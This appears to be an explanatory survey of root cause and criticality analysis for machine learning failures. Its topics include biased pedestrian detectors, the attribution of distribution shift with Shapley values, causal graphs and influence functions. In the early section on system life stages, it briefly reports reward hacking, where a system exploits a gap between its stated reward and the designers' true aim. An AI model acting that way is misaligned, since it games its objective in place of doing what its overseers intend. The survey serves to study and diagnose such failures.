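# Root cause analysis and critical analysis of machine learning failures

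## How machine learning systems fail and how failures are analysed

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes largely from examples. Engineers collect data, and a training procedure adjusts a model's numerical settings until its outputs fit the data. The trained model then handles new inputs. These systems screen loan applications, read chest X-rays and detect pedestrians in front of cars. A failure occurs when a system does not do what people require of it.

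Root cause analysis is a structured way of tracing a failure back to the causes whose removal would prevent it from recurring. Critical analysis, which reliability engineers call criticality analysis, ranks failures by how severe, frequent and hard to detect they are. Both are older than machine learning. The United States armed forces developed a form of criticality analysis for munitions in the 1940s. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) wrote in *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning* that machine learning still lacked a framework for reasoning about failures, while the builders of bridges and nuclear plants had long needed one.

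### The life of a system and its typical faults

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the development of a learned component into four stages: data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Monitoring, in which engineers watch the system in use, is a fifth stage. Each stage has typical faults, which are defects or gaps in data, code, training, configuration or procedure that can lead to a failure.

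At the data stage, people collect examples and label them with the right answers. The typical fault at this stage is including too few examples of some group. A model trained on such data can perform very poorly on that group while its average accuracy stays high. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), a paper on detecting young pedestrians with thermal cameras, notes that standard datasets lack age labels and often fail to show young pedestrians in varied conditions. Without age labels, it is hard to count how many young pedestrians a dataset includes.

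Reinforcement learning trains a system using a reward signal, a score that makes some outputs more likely than others. This signal may not match what the designers want. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) list the resulting failure as "reward hacking", in which the system behaves in unintended ways because the stated reward differs from the true one.

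Evaluation comes next, usually on examples held back from training, and the evaluation software may itself be wrong. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) sorts reported problems in such software by root cause and evaluation step. Of the problems caused by algorithmic errors, 43.3% arose in scoring individual outputs and another 11.0% in combining the scores. Such errors can make a model look better or worse than it is.

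A common problem in deployment is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Saria and Subbaswamy give the example of a model that diagnosed pneumonia well from one hospital's X-rays but performed significantly worse at two other hospital networks.

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Participants in four of the groups said their monitoring lacked measurements at the boundaries between subsystems, often where one team's responsibility ended and another's began. When an alarm went off downstream, they could not tell whether something in the system had broken or only conditions outside it had changed.

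### From fault to error to failure

Dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably trust a system, has a standard account of how a fault becomes a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) places an error between the two. It defines an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". Under this definition, an investigator has to argue for what the fault was.

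A fault can lie dormant for years before some input or condition activates it and produces an error. If the error spreads to the component's boundary, the component fails, and that failure is a fault for whatever depends on the component. Many errors never cause a failure, because a backup catches them or the system overwrites the bad value before using it. The same distinction between errors and failures applies to language-model agents, which carry out long tasks by calling software tools. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) classifies a malformed tool call as only an error if the agent recovers from it, but classifies an unauthorised disclosure as a safety failure regardless of the final answer.

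Sources differ on whether an error comes before or after a fault. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action that gives an incorrect result and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software, so the error comes first. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) applies the order fault, error, failure to learned systems. In Burton's account, limits in the training data or the model's design leave an insufficiency in the model. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, uncover the insufficiency and produce a wrong output. A safety-related failure occurs if that output can lead to an unsafe action and later processing does not compensate for it.

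In a hypothetical example, a car's pedestrian detector misses children at dusk because its training set contains few children in low light. This gap in the training set is the fault, and it lies dormant during the day. When a child steps into the road at dusk, the detector gives the child such a low confidence score that the car's internal list of nearby objects omits the child, which is the error. If the radar picks the child up and the car brakes, the detector has failed without causing the car to fail.

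### Why the chain is harder to follow in a learned system

In ordinary software an investigator can often point to the statement that is wrong. A learned model has no such line, because training data take the place of a detailed specification. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, put the difficulty in a formula from requirements engineering:

D, S ⊨ R

Here D stands for assumptions about the environment, S for the specification of the machine and R for the requirements, and ⊨ means that the left side guarantees the right. For a learned system, S is only partly written down, and D includes whatever the training data happened to contain. A failure may therefore mean that the machine is inadequate, an assumption was false, or the requirement was vague or unrealistic, and an analyst cannot tell which by inspecting the model.

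Failures are also often rates. No detector finds every pedestrian in every image, so a single miss may lie within what the designers accepted. Burton defines the measured failure rate as

λ = (inputs within the assumptions on which the system breaks its guarantee) / (all inputs within the assumptions)

and counts the system as acceptable when 1 − λ exceeds a chosen threshold. The trouble is that λ depends on the mix of inputs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight pedestrian detectors on street images from four datasets. On average the detectors missed 41% of children by day and 63% at night, against 19% and 38% of adults. Suppose one pedestrian in thirty is a child: the overall night-time miss rate is then 38.6%, less than a percentage point above the rate for adults, and the failure has all but vanished into the average. It reappears only when someone measures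 the slice, a subset of inputs that share a feature. Slices are small, though. The night-time percentages for children are all whole multiples of 1/71, which implies a sample of only 71 children, so the exact size of the gap at night is uncertain even if its direction is not.

Finally, the fault may lie far upstream. Leest and colleagues write that machine learning systems "fail silently", meaning that they keep running but make wrong decisions. One of their participants described a data filter that had excluded a quarter of the team's data for a few months before the team noticed. Another spent about two weeks on a rise in false alarms caused by a configuration change several processing stages earlier, where source data entered the system. In five of the seven sessions, the teams had no systematic map of how data flowed through their systems. The literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning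 Systems in Production* (2026) finds that isolating the root cause is the most frequently reported challenge in the field.

### The four steps of root cause analysis

Practice varies between industries, but root cause analysis usually has four steps: describe the problem, build a timeline, separate causes from coincidences, and draw the causal graph.

"Since late October, the detector has missed about six in ten children in the half hour after sunset" is a better description of a failure than "the detector misses children". The timeline then covers everything that changed between the last normal period and the failure. In this example, it might include a new version of the model that engineers released on 20 October and the clocks going back five days later, which moved dusk into the hour when children walk home.

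The new release looks like the cause, so in the third step the engineers test it by running the old version on the October images. If the old version misses just as many children, the release was a coincidence. The weakness was already there, and the clock change exposed more children to it. The causal graph then has no arrow from the release. One arrow runs from the gap in the training data to low confidence at dusk, another runs from the clock change to more children on the road at dusk, and both lead on to the missed detections.

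Bennaceur and colleagues carried out a real version of the third step in a driving simulator, using an automatic braking system built around a standard object detector. They varied one factor at a time. With weather and clothing contrast held constant, the system consistently failed to detect children confidently enough to brake, while its detection of adults was comparatively stable. Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children cut the collision rate in the previously failing scenarios from 100% to 0% in normal weather. Training on 50 examples made almost no difference.

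This supports the view that the data were at fault, with two reservations. The added examples were simulated, like the tests, so the extra training may also have taught the detector how a simulator draws people. A different change also worked nearly as well. When the team made the car brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85%, child collisions fell to 2 in 25 runs without any retraining. A successful remedy shows that it acted on a cause of the failure, but a failure may have several such causes. This is one reason investigators disagree about whether to name a single root cause at all.

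### Five whys, fishbone and fault tree

Investigators have simple tools for organising the search. The five whys, which Taiichi Ohno described at Toyota, consists of asking "why?" about each answer in turn. For the invented detector it might go as follows:

1. Why did the car not brake? The detector reported no pedestrian.
2. Why not? It gives low confidence to children in poor light.
3. Why? It saw few such children in training.
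4. Why? The survey cars collected images on weekdays during working hours.
5. Why then? The data requirements set a number of images and did not mention age or time of day.

The last answer points to a procedure that someone can change. It is also consistent with *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which puts safety requirements before data management. But the method follows only one path, and the investigator could have chosen a different third answer. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019) found that all 24 of the best-performing methods missed children more often than adults, and offered two kinds of explanation. Children are scarce in the images, partly because they are at school in working hours. They are also harder to detect because they are small and move in more varied ways. An investigator who followed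 the explanation about size would have ended with the camera's resolution.

A fishbone diagram guards against this by setting rival causes side by side. Kaoru Ishikawa popularised it in the 1960s. The failure is the head of the fish, and each bone is a category of possible cause. Written as a table, with a check for each candidate, the diagram for the detector could look like this:

| Bone | Candidate cause | Check |
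|---|---|---|
| Data | Few children in low light | Count children by time of day |
| Model | Small figures carry too little detail | Test on adults far enough away to look as small |
| Evaluation | No age labels, so an average hid the gap | Label ages and measure again |
| Environment | Shadow and motion blur at dusk | Repeat the same scenes in daylight |
| Procedure | A camera change without a new test | Compare the change log with the miss rate |

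The diagram does not show which candidate cause is right or how the candidates combine. A fault tree shows how they combine by starting from one unwanted event at the top and breaking it down through logical gates. An AND gate means that all the events below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For example, "the car does not brake for a child" requires that the detector misses the child AND that the radar backup fails. The detector's miss may come from a dirty lens OR from the model.

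Assigning probabilities to the events at the bottom of the fault tree lets us calculate the probability of the event at the top. Suppose the model misses a child in any one image with probability 0.4, and the car fails to brake only if the model misses the child in five consecutive images. If the misses are independent, the probability that the car fails to brake is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If they share a cause, such as the child's size, one miss makes the others nearly certain, and the probability is close to 40%. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats a learned sign detector in a fault tree as a component that fails at random with a constant probability per image, and describes a consistently wrong detector as the worst case. That worst case is the more plausible model for the children at dusk.

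### Ranking, and the direction of analysis

Few teams can pursue every failure this far, so they use critical analysis to decide which to take first. They score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and some multiply the scores into a risk priority number. Which failures a team prioritises also affects design. When Bennaceur and colleagues adjusted their detector's architecture and decision thresholds, it missed fewer children but caused more unnecessary braking. Unnecessary braking is frequent and easy to notice, but missing a child is far worse, though rarer, so someone has to decide how much of one error to accept to reduce the other.

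Engineers can analyse failures forward or backward. Forward analysis lists the ways each component could fail, called its failure modes, and traces their effects. The usual method is failure mode and effects analysis. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts this method to learned systems, and its list of failure sources includes label errors, changes in the interfaces of outside tools, and unclear rules about whom to alert. Backward analysis starts with a failure that has happened and traces its causes. Fault trees also work backward from a failure, but engineers often draw them before anything has gone wrong, starting from an imagined failure.

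Burton argues that learned systems need both forward and backward analysis. Forward analysis can only cover conditions that somebody has thought of, and nobody can fully describe the range of inputs a car will meet. Backward analysis finds the unforeseen conditions, but only after a failure in testing or on the road. Its findings are of lasting use only if they become part of a continuing process of reporting and correction.

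### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about the causes of machine learning failures varies greatly in strength. Theory shows what it means to divide a failure among several causes, given assumptions about how those causes interact. Controlled experiments can establish that a factor makes a difference, though strictly only in the set-up tested. One example is ablation, in which researchers remove one component and measure what changes. Researchers usually test diagnostic tools by planting known faults and counting how many the tools locate, but real faults may be harder to find. Studies of faults and of engineers at work, such as the focus groups of Leest and colleagues, show what goes wrong in practice but depend on records and memory. Companies also write postmortems, which describe a failure, its causes and the changes made afterwards. They have the best access to the system, but also a stake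 in how the failure is presented. Outside accident investigators are more independent, but they see few cases, mostly severe ones.

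## The theory of dividing a failure among its causes

Most claims about causes rest on a counterfactual test, under which X is a cause of a failure if the failure would not have happened without X. The philosopher David Lewis developed a formal account of causation based on this idea. Engineers use the test whenever they rerun a failure with one thing changed. In the example of the pedestrian detector, the old version of the model missed just as many children, which ruled out the new release as the cause.

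The test gives odd results when two causes are each enough on their own. Suppose the car's lens is dirty, the model would have missed the child even with a clean lens, and nothing else is wrong. Fixing only the lens or only the model would not have prevented the miss, so the test counts neither as a cause.

Causes that act only together create the opposite problem. The car fails to brake only if the detector misses the child and the radar backup fails too. Removing either fault would make the car brake, so both pass the test. If passing meant full responsibility, their shares would add up to 200%, whereas the shares of the lens and the model would add up to zero. The test separates causes from coincidences, but it doesn't measure how much each cause contributed.

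### Why–because graphs

A why–because graph turns the counterfactual test into a procedure for investigating accidents. Peter Ladkin and Karsten Loer applied it to aviation accidents in 1998, and investigators have also used it for railway, marine and computer-related accidents. Each node in the graph is a factor, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop. The investigator starts from the accident, works backwards and applies two tests at every node:

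- The counterfactual test asks whether the effect could have occurred without this cause. If it could, the cause does not belong there.
- The causal sufficiency test asks whether all the listed causes together guarantee the effect. If they do not, a cause is missing.

Suppose an investigator explains "the car did not brake" only by "the detector missed the child". This explanation passes the counterfactual test but fails the sufficiency test, because a working radar would still have triggered the brakes. The investigator therefore has to keep looking, and finds the radar fault. With the five whys method, the investigator could have gone straight from the detector to its training data and never reached the radar. A second investigator can also check each arrow in the graph separately, and dispute one while accepting the rest.

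Failures with two sufficient causes are still hard to handle. The dirty lens and the weak model each fail the counterfactual test, because removing only one would not have prevented the failure, so neither can appear in the graph alone. An investigator can merge them into one factor, "the lens was dirty or the model was weak", which passes the test, but the merged factor doesn't show how to weigh its parts.

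Learned systems add a further difficulty, because the sufficiency test requires causes to guarantee the failure. A shortage of children in the training data raises the proportion of children that the detector misses, but does not guarantee that it will miss a particular child on a particular evening. For such failures, it makes more sense to start from a rise in the error rate and work out how much of it each cause accounts for.

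### Two ways for performance to fall

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. The model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people whose employment is hard to predict, or people of the same age and education may have different chances of employment in the two states.

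X stands for the inputs and Y for the correct answer. A change in the mix of inputs, P(X), is commonly called covariate shift. A change in the relation between input and correct answer, P(Y | X), is called outcome shift or concept drift. Real cases usually combine the two, and the remedies differ. If the mix has changed, engineers can often give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new cases. If the relation has changed, the model may learn the wrong relation from the old examples, and engineers may need new labels or additional inputs.

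To separate the two, researchers work with expected loss. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. If every mistake counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, the expected loss is simply the error rate. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write Z₀(x) for the expected loss on inputs of kind x before the change and Z₁(x) for the expected loss afterwards. With E₀ as the average over the old mix and E₁ as the average over the new one, the change in expected loss is

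E₁[Z₁] − E₀[Z₀] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

The bracketed term measures the effect of changing the mix of inputs while holding the loss on each kind of input at its old level. The last term measures the effect of changing the losses under the new mix. The equation is exact because E₁[Z₀] is added once and subtracted once.

### A worked example

A hypothetical model flags fraudulent card payments. At first, 90% of payments are easy cases made in shops, with an error rate of 5%, and 10% are hard cases made online, with an error rate of 20%. The total error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. A year later, 40% of payments are made online. Fraudsters have also learned to imitate honest online customers, so the same pattern of spending is more likely to be fraud, and the error rate on online payments has risen to 30%. The total error rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%, a rise of 8.5 percentage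 points.

Dividing the rise requires two more figures, which describe situations that never occurred:

| | Old error rates | New error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix of payments | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| New mix of payments | 11.0% | 15.0% |

If the mix changes first, the total error rate goes from 6.5% to 11%, and then to 15% when the error rate on online payments changes. The mix accounts for 4.5 points and the change in the online error rate for 4.0, the same division that Singh and colleagues' equation gives. If the online error rate changes first, the total goes from 6.5% to 7.5% and then to 15%, so the change in the online error rate accounts for only 1.0 point and the mix for 7.5.

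The two answers differ by 3 points because an extra 30% of payments are online and each online payment is 10 percentage points more likely to produce an error than before (0.3 × 10 = 3). Neither change would have produced these points alone, just as neither the detector nor the radar would have caused the crash alone, but all of them are attributed to whichever change comes second.

### The Shapley value

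In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing the gains of a game among players who cooperate. Each player's share is the average amount that player adds on joining, taken over every possible order of joining. The payments example has two players, the mix and the error rate, so there are two orders. The mix's share is (4.5 + 7.5) / 2 = 6.0 points and the changed error rate's share is (4.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 2.5, which splits the 3 shared points equally between them.

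For n causes, the share of cause j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with j) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T of causes other than j. The value v(T) is the change in performance when only the causes in T have changed, and |T| is the number of causes in T. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the causes in which exactly those in T come before j.

The case for this rule is that no other rule meets four conditions at once:

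- The shares add up to the total.
- Two causes that add the same amount to every combination of the others receive equal shares.
- A cause that never makes a difference receives nothing.
- If two totals are added together, the shares in them add up as well.

The rule also corrects the totals from the counterfactual test. The dirty lens and the weak model each get half the responsibility for the miss, and the detector and the radar each get half for the crash.

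The radar and the lens get equal shares, but repairing the radar alone would have prevented the crash and cleaning the lens alone would not have. A Shapley share is therefore a poor forecast of a repair's effect. If the fraud team brought the online error rate back to 20% today, the total would fall from 15% to 11%, a drop of 4.0 points, although the Shapley share is only 2.5. Returning to the old mix would cut the total by 7.5 points, although its share is only 6.0. A team choosing what to repair needs these gains, which are measured from the present situation, more than it needs the shares.

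### Shares on a causal graph

Real systems have many variables, and one change can spread through several of them. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues handled this with a causal graph in *Why did the distribution change?* (2021). An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Each variable has a mechanism, which is its probability distribution given its direct causes. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) distinguishes two ways for a mechanism to change. For a variable with no causes in the graph, such as a customer's age, the distribution itself changes. For any other variable, the way it depends on its causes changes.

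The mechanisms multiply together to give the distribution of the whole system:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

An analyst can therefore replace the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time and measure the effect on a chosen result, such as average income. The effect of each replacement depends on the order, so Budhathoki and colleagues averaged over all orders with the Shapley value. They assumed that each mechanism can change without affecting the others, and that the arrows stay the same. Their method counts each change only once. If customers become older, many variables that depend on age will shift too, but only the mechanism for age has changed, so the method attributes the whole change in the result to it.

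They tested the method on simulated data in which a target variable was the sum of several independent inputs, and they shifted the averages of some inputs by known amounts. When they fitted a linear model, the right kind for these data, the estimated shares were close to the truth even with 500 observations. With a more flexible model, the error grew as the shifts became larger. Because each input in a simple sum adds the same amount whatever the order, the simulation tested how well the method estimates shares when order doesn't matter. It did not address how to divide an effect that causes produce only together.

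They also applied the method to 30,718 records from the United States census of 1994, to explain why men had higher incomes than women. In their graph, education influences occupation and both influence income. The mechanism for occupation contributed most to the income difference, meaning that men and women with the same education went into different jobs.

*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) used the same graph on 2015 data for about 32,500 workers and reached a different result. Women's slightly higher education narrowed the pay gap of $7.91 an hour, and differences in occupation widened it by slightly more. Most of the gap was a difference in pay between men and women with the same education and occupation. The two datasets are 21 years apart, and the earlier one recorded only whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, so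 the studies do not contradict each other outright. But neither result can be checked against a known right answer. The largest share in the later study is the least informative, because it covers everything outside the graph, including work experience and discrimination.

### From changed data to a failing model

A small change in the data may harm a model more than a large one. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the change in the model's performance, rather than the change in the data. This also distinguishes its method from monitors that only detect a shift, such as the one in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025), which compares camera images with training images in a simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles. A warning from that monitor can make the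 vehicles fall back to a safer mode, but it does not measure how much error the shift has caused.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that the analyst knows the causal graph and has data on every variable in it, that the mechanisms change independently of one another, and that every kind of case that occurs in the new setting also occurs in the old one.

Zhang and colleagues estimated performance in situations that never occurred by giving the old cases new weights. In the payments example, online payments went from 10% to 40% of the total, so each old online payment counts four times. Shop payments went from 90% to 60%, so each old shop payment counts as two-thirds of a payment. The weighted error rate is then 11%, the figure in the table for the new mix with the old error rates. With many variables, nobody can read the weights off a table, so the researchers trained classifiers to tell old cases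 from new ones and calculated the weights from the classifiers' probabilities.

On artificial data with five variables, the method attributed the loss of accuracy to the changes the researchers had introduced. In a harder test with generated images of faces, they altered between one and six of nine attributes and checked whether the method assigned the largest shares of the loss to those attributes. It scored roughly 90% on average, but only 72% when two attributes had changed. The high scores for many changes are less impressive than they look, because picking six of the nine attributes at random would get two-thirds of them right on average.

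In their most useful experiment, they removed many of the older patients from a set of intensive care records from the American Midwest, trained a model on the rest to predict deaths, and tested it in the South. The method assigned 29.5% of the rise in error to the difference in patients' ages. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the gap in performance between the two regions by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining on the few Southern records they had allowed themselves. The result shows that a cause's share of a failure can point to a good repair, although the researchers had created the age problem themselves and knew it was there.

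### Whether every order should count

The strongest challenge to the averaging is in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2021 paper that introduced it. Zhou and colleagues argue that the Shapley value can average over orders that are causally impossible. Their example is a shop's revenue, which equals units sold multiplied by average price. Because the price influences how many units customers buy, Zhou and colleagues change the price first and then calculate how much the change in units added to revenue at the new price.

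They compared the two rules on simulated sales. Both matched the true contributions when only the price had changed, and their ordered rule came closer when price and units had both changed. This is weaker evidence for the ordered rule than it seems, because they also used causal order to define the true contributions.

In the payments example, the kind of payment influences whether it is fraudulent, so the ordered rule changes the mix first. It attributes 4.5 points to the mix and 4.0 to the changed error rate, instead of 6.0 and 2.5. But an arrow from payment type to fraud does not mean that the mix changed before the fraudsters' methods did. If mechanisms can change independently, as Budhathoki and colleagues assumed, the fraudsters could have changed their methods while only 10% of payments were online, so either order is possible. The ordered rule suits a company that wants to know how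 much the new mix of payments would have worsened the model's performance if fraud had stayed the same, while the Shapley value suits one that has no reason to put either change first.

A fixed order also takes less computation. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues, who allow either rule, point out that with K explanatory variables a fixed order needs about K hypothetical situations, while the Shapley value needs 2^(K+1). For ten variables, that means about 10 situations compared with 2,048. Zhou and colleagues report that their method took 1.6 seconds on a laptop for a system of more than 130 business measures, about 400 times faster than the earlier method.

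### What the calculation needs

The causal graph matters most, and data alone rarely determine it. Zhang and colleagues showed the graph's importance with a case in which only the relation between input and answer had changed. With the correct graph, the method attributed none of the loss to the inputs. With the arrow reversed, it spread the loss over both mechanisms, and nothing in the output revealed the mistake. Budhathoki and colleagues drew their census graph partly with an algorithm but relied on general knowledge to decide the direction of the arrows.

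A graph can also be wrong because it leaves out the software that records the data. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, consider a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, subscribers may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or the software may have failed to match some subscribers to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros. The recorded data can look the same in both cases.

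They estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, without new labels. One method, reweighting the old cases, treats any shift as a real change in behaviour. Its estimates were off by 0.01 on average when behaviour had changed, but by 0.16 when the matching had failed. Another method, which treats every shift as a recording fault, was off by 0.05 when the matching had failed and by 0.41 when behaviour had changed. When applied to the wrong kind of shift, each method did worse than assuming that the score had not changed.

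Their own method uses the logs of the data software to recreate each known fault on old, labelled data. It then applies the counterfactual test to a repair, estimating how much performance would recover if engineers fixed only that fault. In a twelve-week demonstration with five planted faults, repairing a fault that affected a large share of the records in week 6 would have gained little. In week 12, restoring one stale data source would have lowered the score. The method missed a sharp fall in week 8, when the proportion of subscribers leaving almost doubled. It also depends on engineers having identified the faults correctly.

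Overlap is the next requirement. Suppose the card company introduces payments by voice command. No weighting of old payments can show how the model would have handled these under the old conditions, because there were none. Cai and colleagues deal with this by comparing the old and new relations only on a shared population, made up mostly of cases that are common in both periods. Their division has three parts:

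1. The old mix gives way to the shared one. If this part is large, the new setting has more of the cases that were already hard, and reweighting the training data may help.
2. The relation between input and answer changes within the shared population. A large value here calls for new labels or additional inputs.
3. The shared mix gives way to the new one. A large value means that the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training, so engineers should collect more of them.

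For the payments, the formula that Cai and colleagues prefer gives a shared population with 9 shop payments for every 2 online ones. The two changes of mix then account for 6.7 points and the changed relation for 1.8. The three earlier divisions of the same 8.5 points gave 4.5 to the mix and 4.0 to the relation, 7.5 and 1.0, and 6.0 and 2.5. All four attribute more than half of the total to the mix, which is a safer conclusion than any of the exact figures.

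Finally, the calculation needs correct answers from deployment, which often arrive late. They took 37 days for the music service and can take many months for loans. The method of Leest and colleagues avoids the wait, but it assumes that the relation between input and answer has stayed the same wherever the data are comparable.

The labels may also have changed. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, studied a model that outlines lesions in brain scans of 53 patients with multiple sclerosis. When they tested it against a different expert's outlines, they attributed most of the drop in performance to the change of expert. When they tested it on scans from a different hospital, they attributed most of the drop to the change in scanning. These are the results one would hope for, but the shares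 varied widely from case to case, and nobody knows the true values. The share for the change of expert averaged 7.4%, with a spread of 8.9%. A drop that comes from a change of expert may also mean only that the two experts disagree, not that the model has become worse.

Even with everything else in place, a small sample can make the error as large as the share being estimated. Zhang and colleagues ran one test in which they could calculate the correct share exactly, 0.169. Their estimate was typically off by about 0.18 with 1,000 observations and by about 0.04 with 50,000. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues have since improved on this by combining reweighting with regression, so that only one of the two has to be right for each mechanism. They also added confidence intervals, without which a table of shares looks far more certain than it is.

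### What the shares leave out

The shares divide a change in the average, and an average can hide a badly affected slice, such as the children at night. The method of Singh and colleagues searches for any sufficiently large group whose performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance, then tests which variables could explain the fall. It does not need a detailed causal graph. However, it keeps every explanation that the data do not rule out, so a small dataset may leave many possible explanations.

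Error can also rise without the model becoming a worse fit. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) compares ordinary predictors with ideal ones built with knowledge of the new distribution. The ideal predictors' performance also changes, because the task becomes easier or harder. Some of the 6.0 points attributed to the mix of payments may therefore be errors that no model could have avoided with the same information.

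All of these calculations keep the model fixed, but companies retrain their models regularly. *TRACE* (2026) considers a hospital that replaces a model with one trained on newer patients, which then does worse on the original patients. It divides the drop in performance among the shift in the data, instability in the retraining and ordinary error in generalising from a sample. Linking a mistake to individual training examples requires experiments on the training process.

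The shares also cover only the causes in the graph. The mix of payments receives 6.0 points whether customers moved online because the company closed its shops, because a competitor went bankrupt or because of an epidemic. Systems theories of accidents also examine managers, regulators and the pressures on them, but the Shapley value has no term for a manager's failure to warn the fraud team. If the company closed the shops itself, its managers knew months in advance that online payments would grow, and could have asked the fraud team to test the model on the new mix before the first shop closed.

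## Experiments that trace behaviour back to training

The fraud team can divide its extra errors between the new mix of payments and the new methods of fraud without knowing how the model learned to make those errors. Finding out how it learned them requires experiments on the training. The strongest experiment applies the counterfactual test to training. It changes one thing, such as a group of training examples, trains a second model with everything else the same, and measures whether the behaviour is still there.

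Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on small language models in *Under the Influence*. They studied words like "anymore", which English allows in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". Their largest model picked the correct sentence in 86% of 100 pairs. When they removed the training sentences that used such words correctly and trained again, the score fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so most of the ability evidently came from those sentences.

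The results for facts were less clear-cut. The researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and for less common names they also removed sentences that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, because the retrained model lost 261 facts but gained about 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to less competition between answers. For example, with Warsaw gone from the training text, the model could answer Prague when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic.

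Some of the movement may also be luck. Training usually starts from random settings and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected error of any prediction about retraining into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

Here f is the result of retraining, f̂ is the prediction and E is the average over many runs. A better method can reduce the first part. The second is the variation between runs, which no analysis of the data can explain. Researchers can average it out by repeating each run, or remove it by fixing every random choice. Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so the large effects they report are more trustworthy than the small ones.

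Repeating training runs takes a lot of computing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each run took the equivalent of one H100 AI chip running for about 20,000 hours. Testing every training document separately would take one run per document.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the result of retraining without doing it. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into machine learning. The idea is to give one training example slightly more weight and calculate how the finished model would shift. For a training example z and a test case z_test, the influence is

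I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on the training example z changes with each parameter, and ∇L(z_test) does the same for the test case. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the model's parameters. Where it curves sharply, the other examples keep z from moving the parameters much. Removing one of n examples lowers its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss is −I/n. A positive value means that the example was lowering the test loss.

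To see how the estimate works, suppose the model is a single number, its guess of how long a delivery takes, and the training deliveries took 2, 3, 4, 5 and 16 minutes. If the loss is half the squared error, the best guess is the average, 6. The gradient for the slow delivery is 6 − 16 = −10 and H is 1, so the estimated effect of removing that delivery is −10/5 = −2, which gives a new guess of 4. The true average of the other four is 3.5. The estimate is off because the formula is a linear approximation around the current model, and removing a fifth of the data is a large change. With 1,000 deliveries, the predicted change would be off by one part in a thousand.

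Koh and Liang checked the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn and retrained the model each time, and the changes in loss closely matched the formula's predictions. The method also found harmful training images that were correctly labelled, such as a 7 that lowered the model's confidence when classifying another 7.

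### Why the estimates go wrong

The derivation assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks, including large language models, usually break both assumptions. Their size is also a problem because H has one entry for every pair of parameters, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Researchers therefore use simplified versions of H, and methods such as K-FAC, EK-FAC and TRAK differ largely in how they simplify it.

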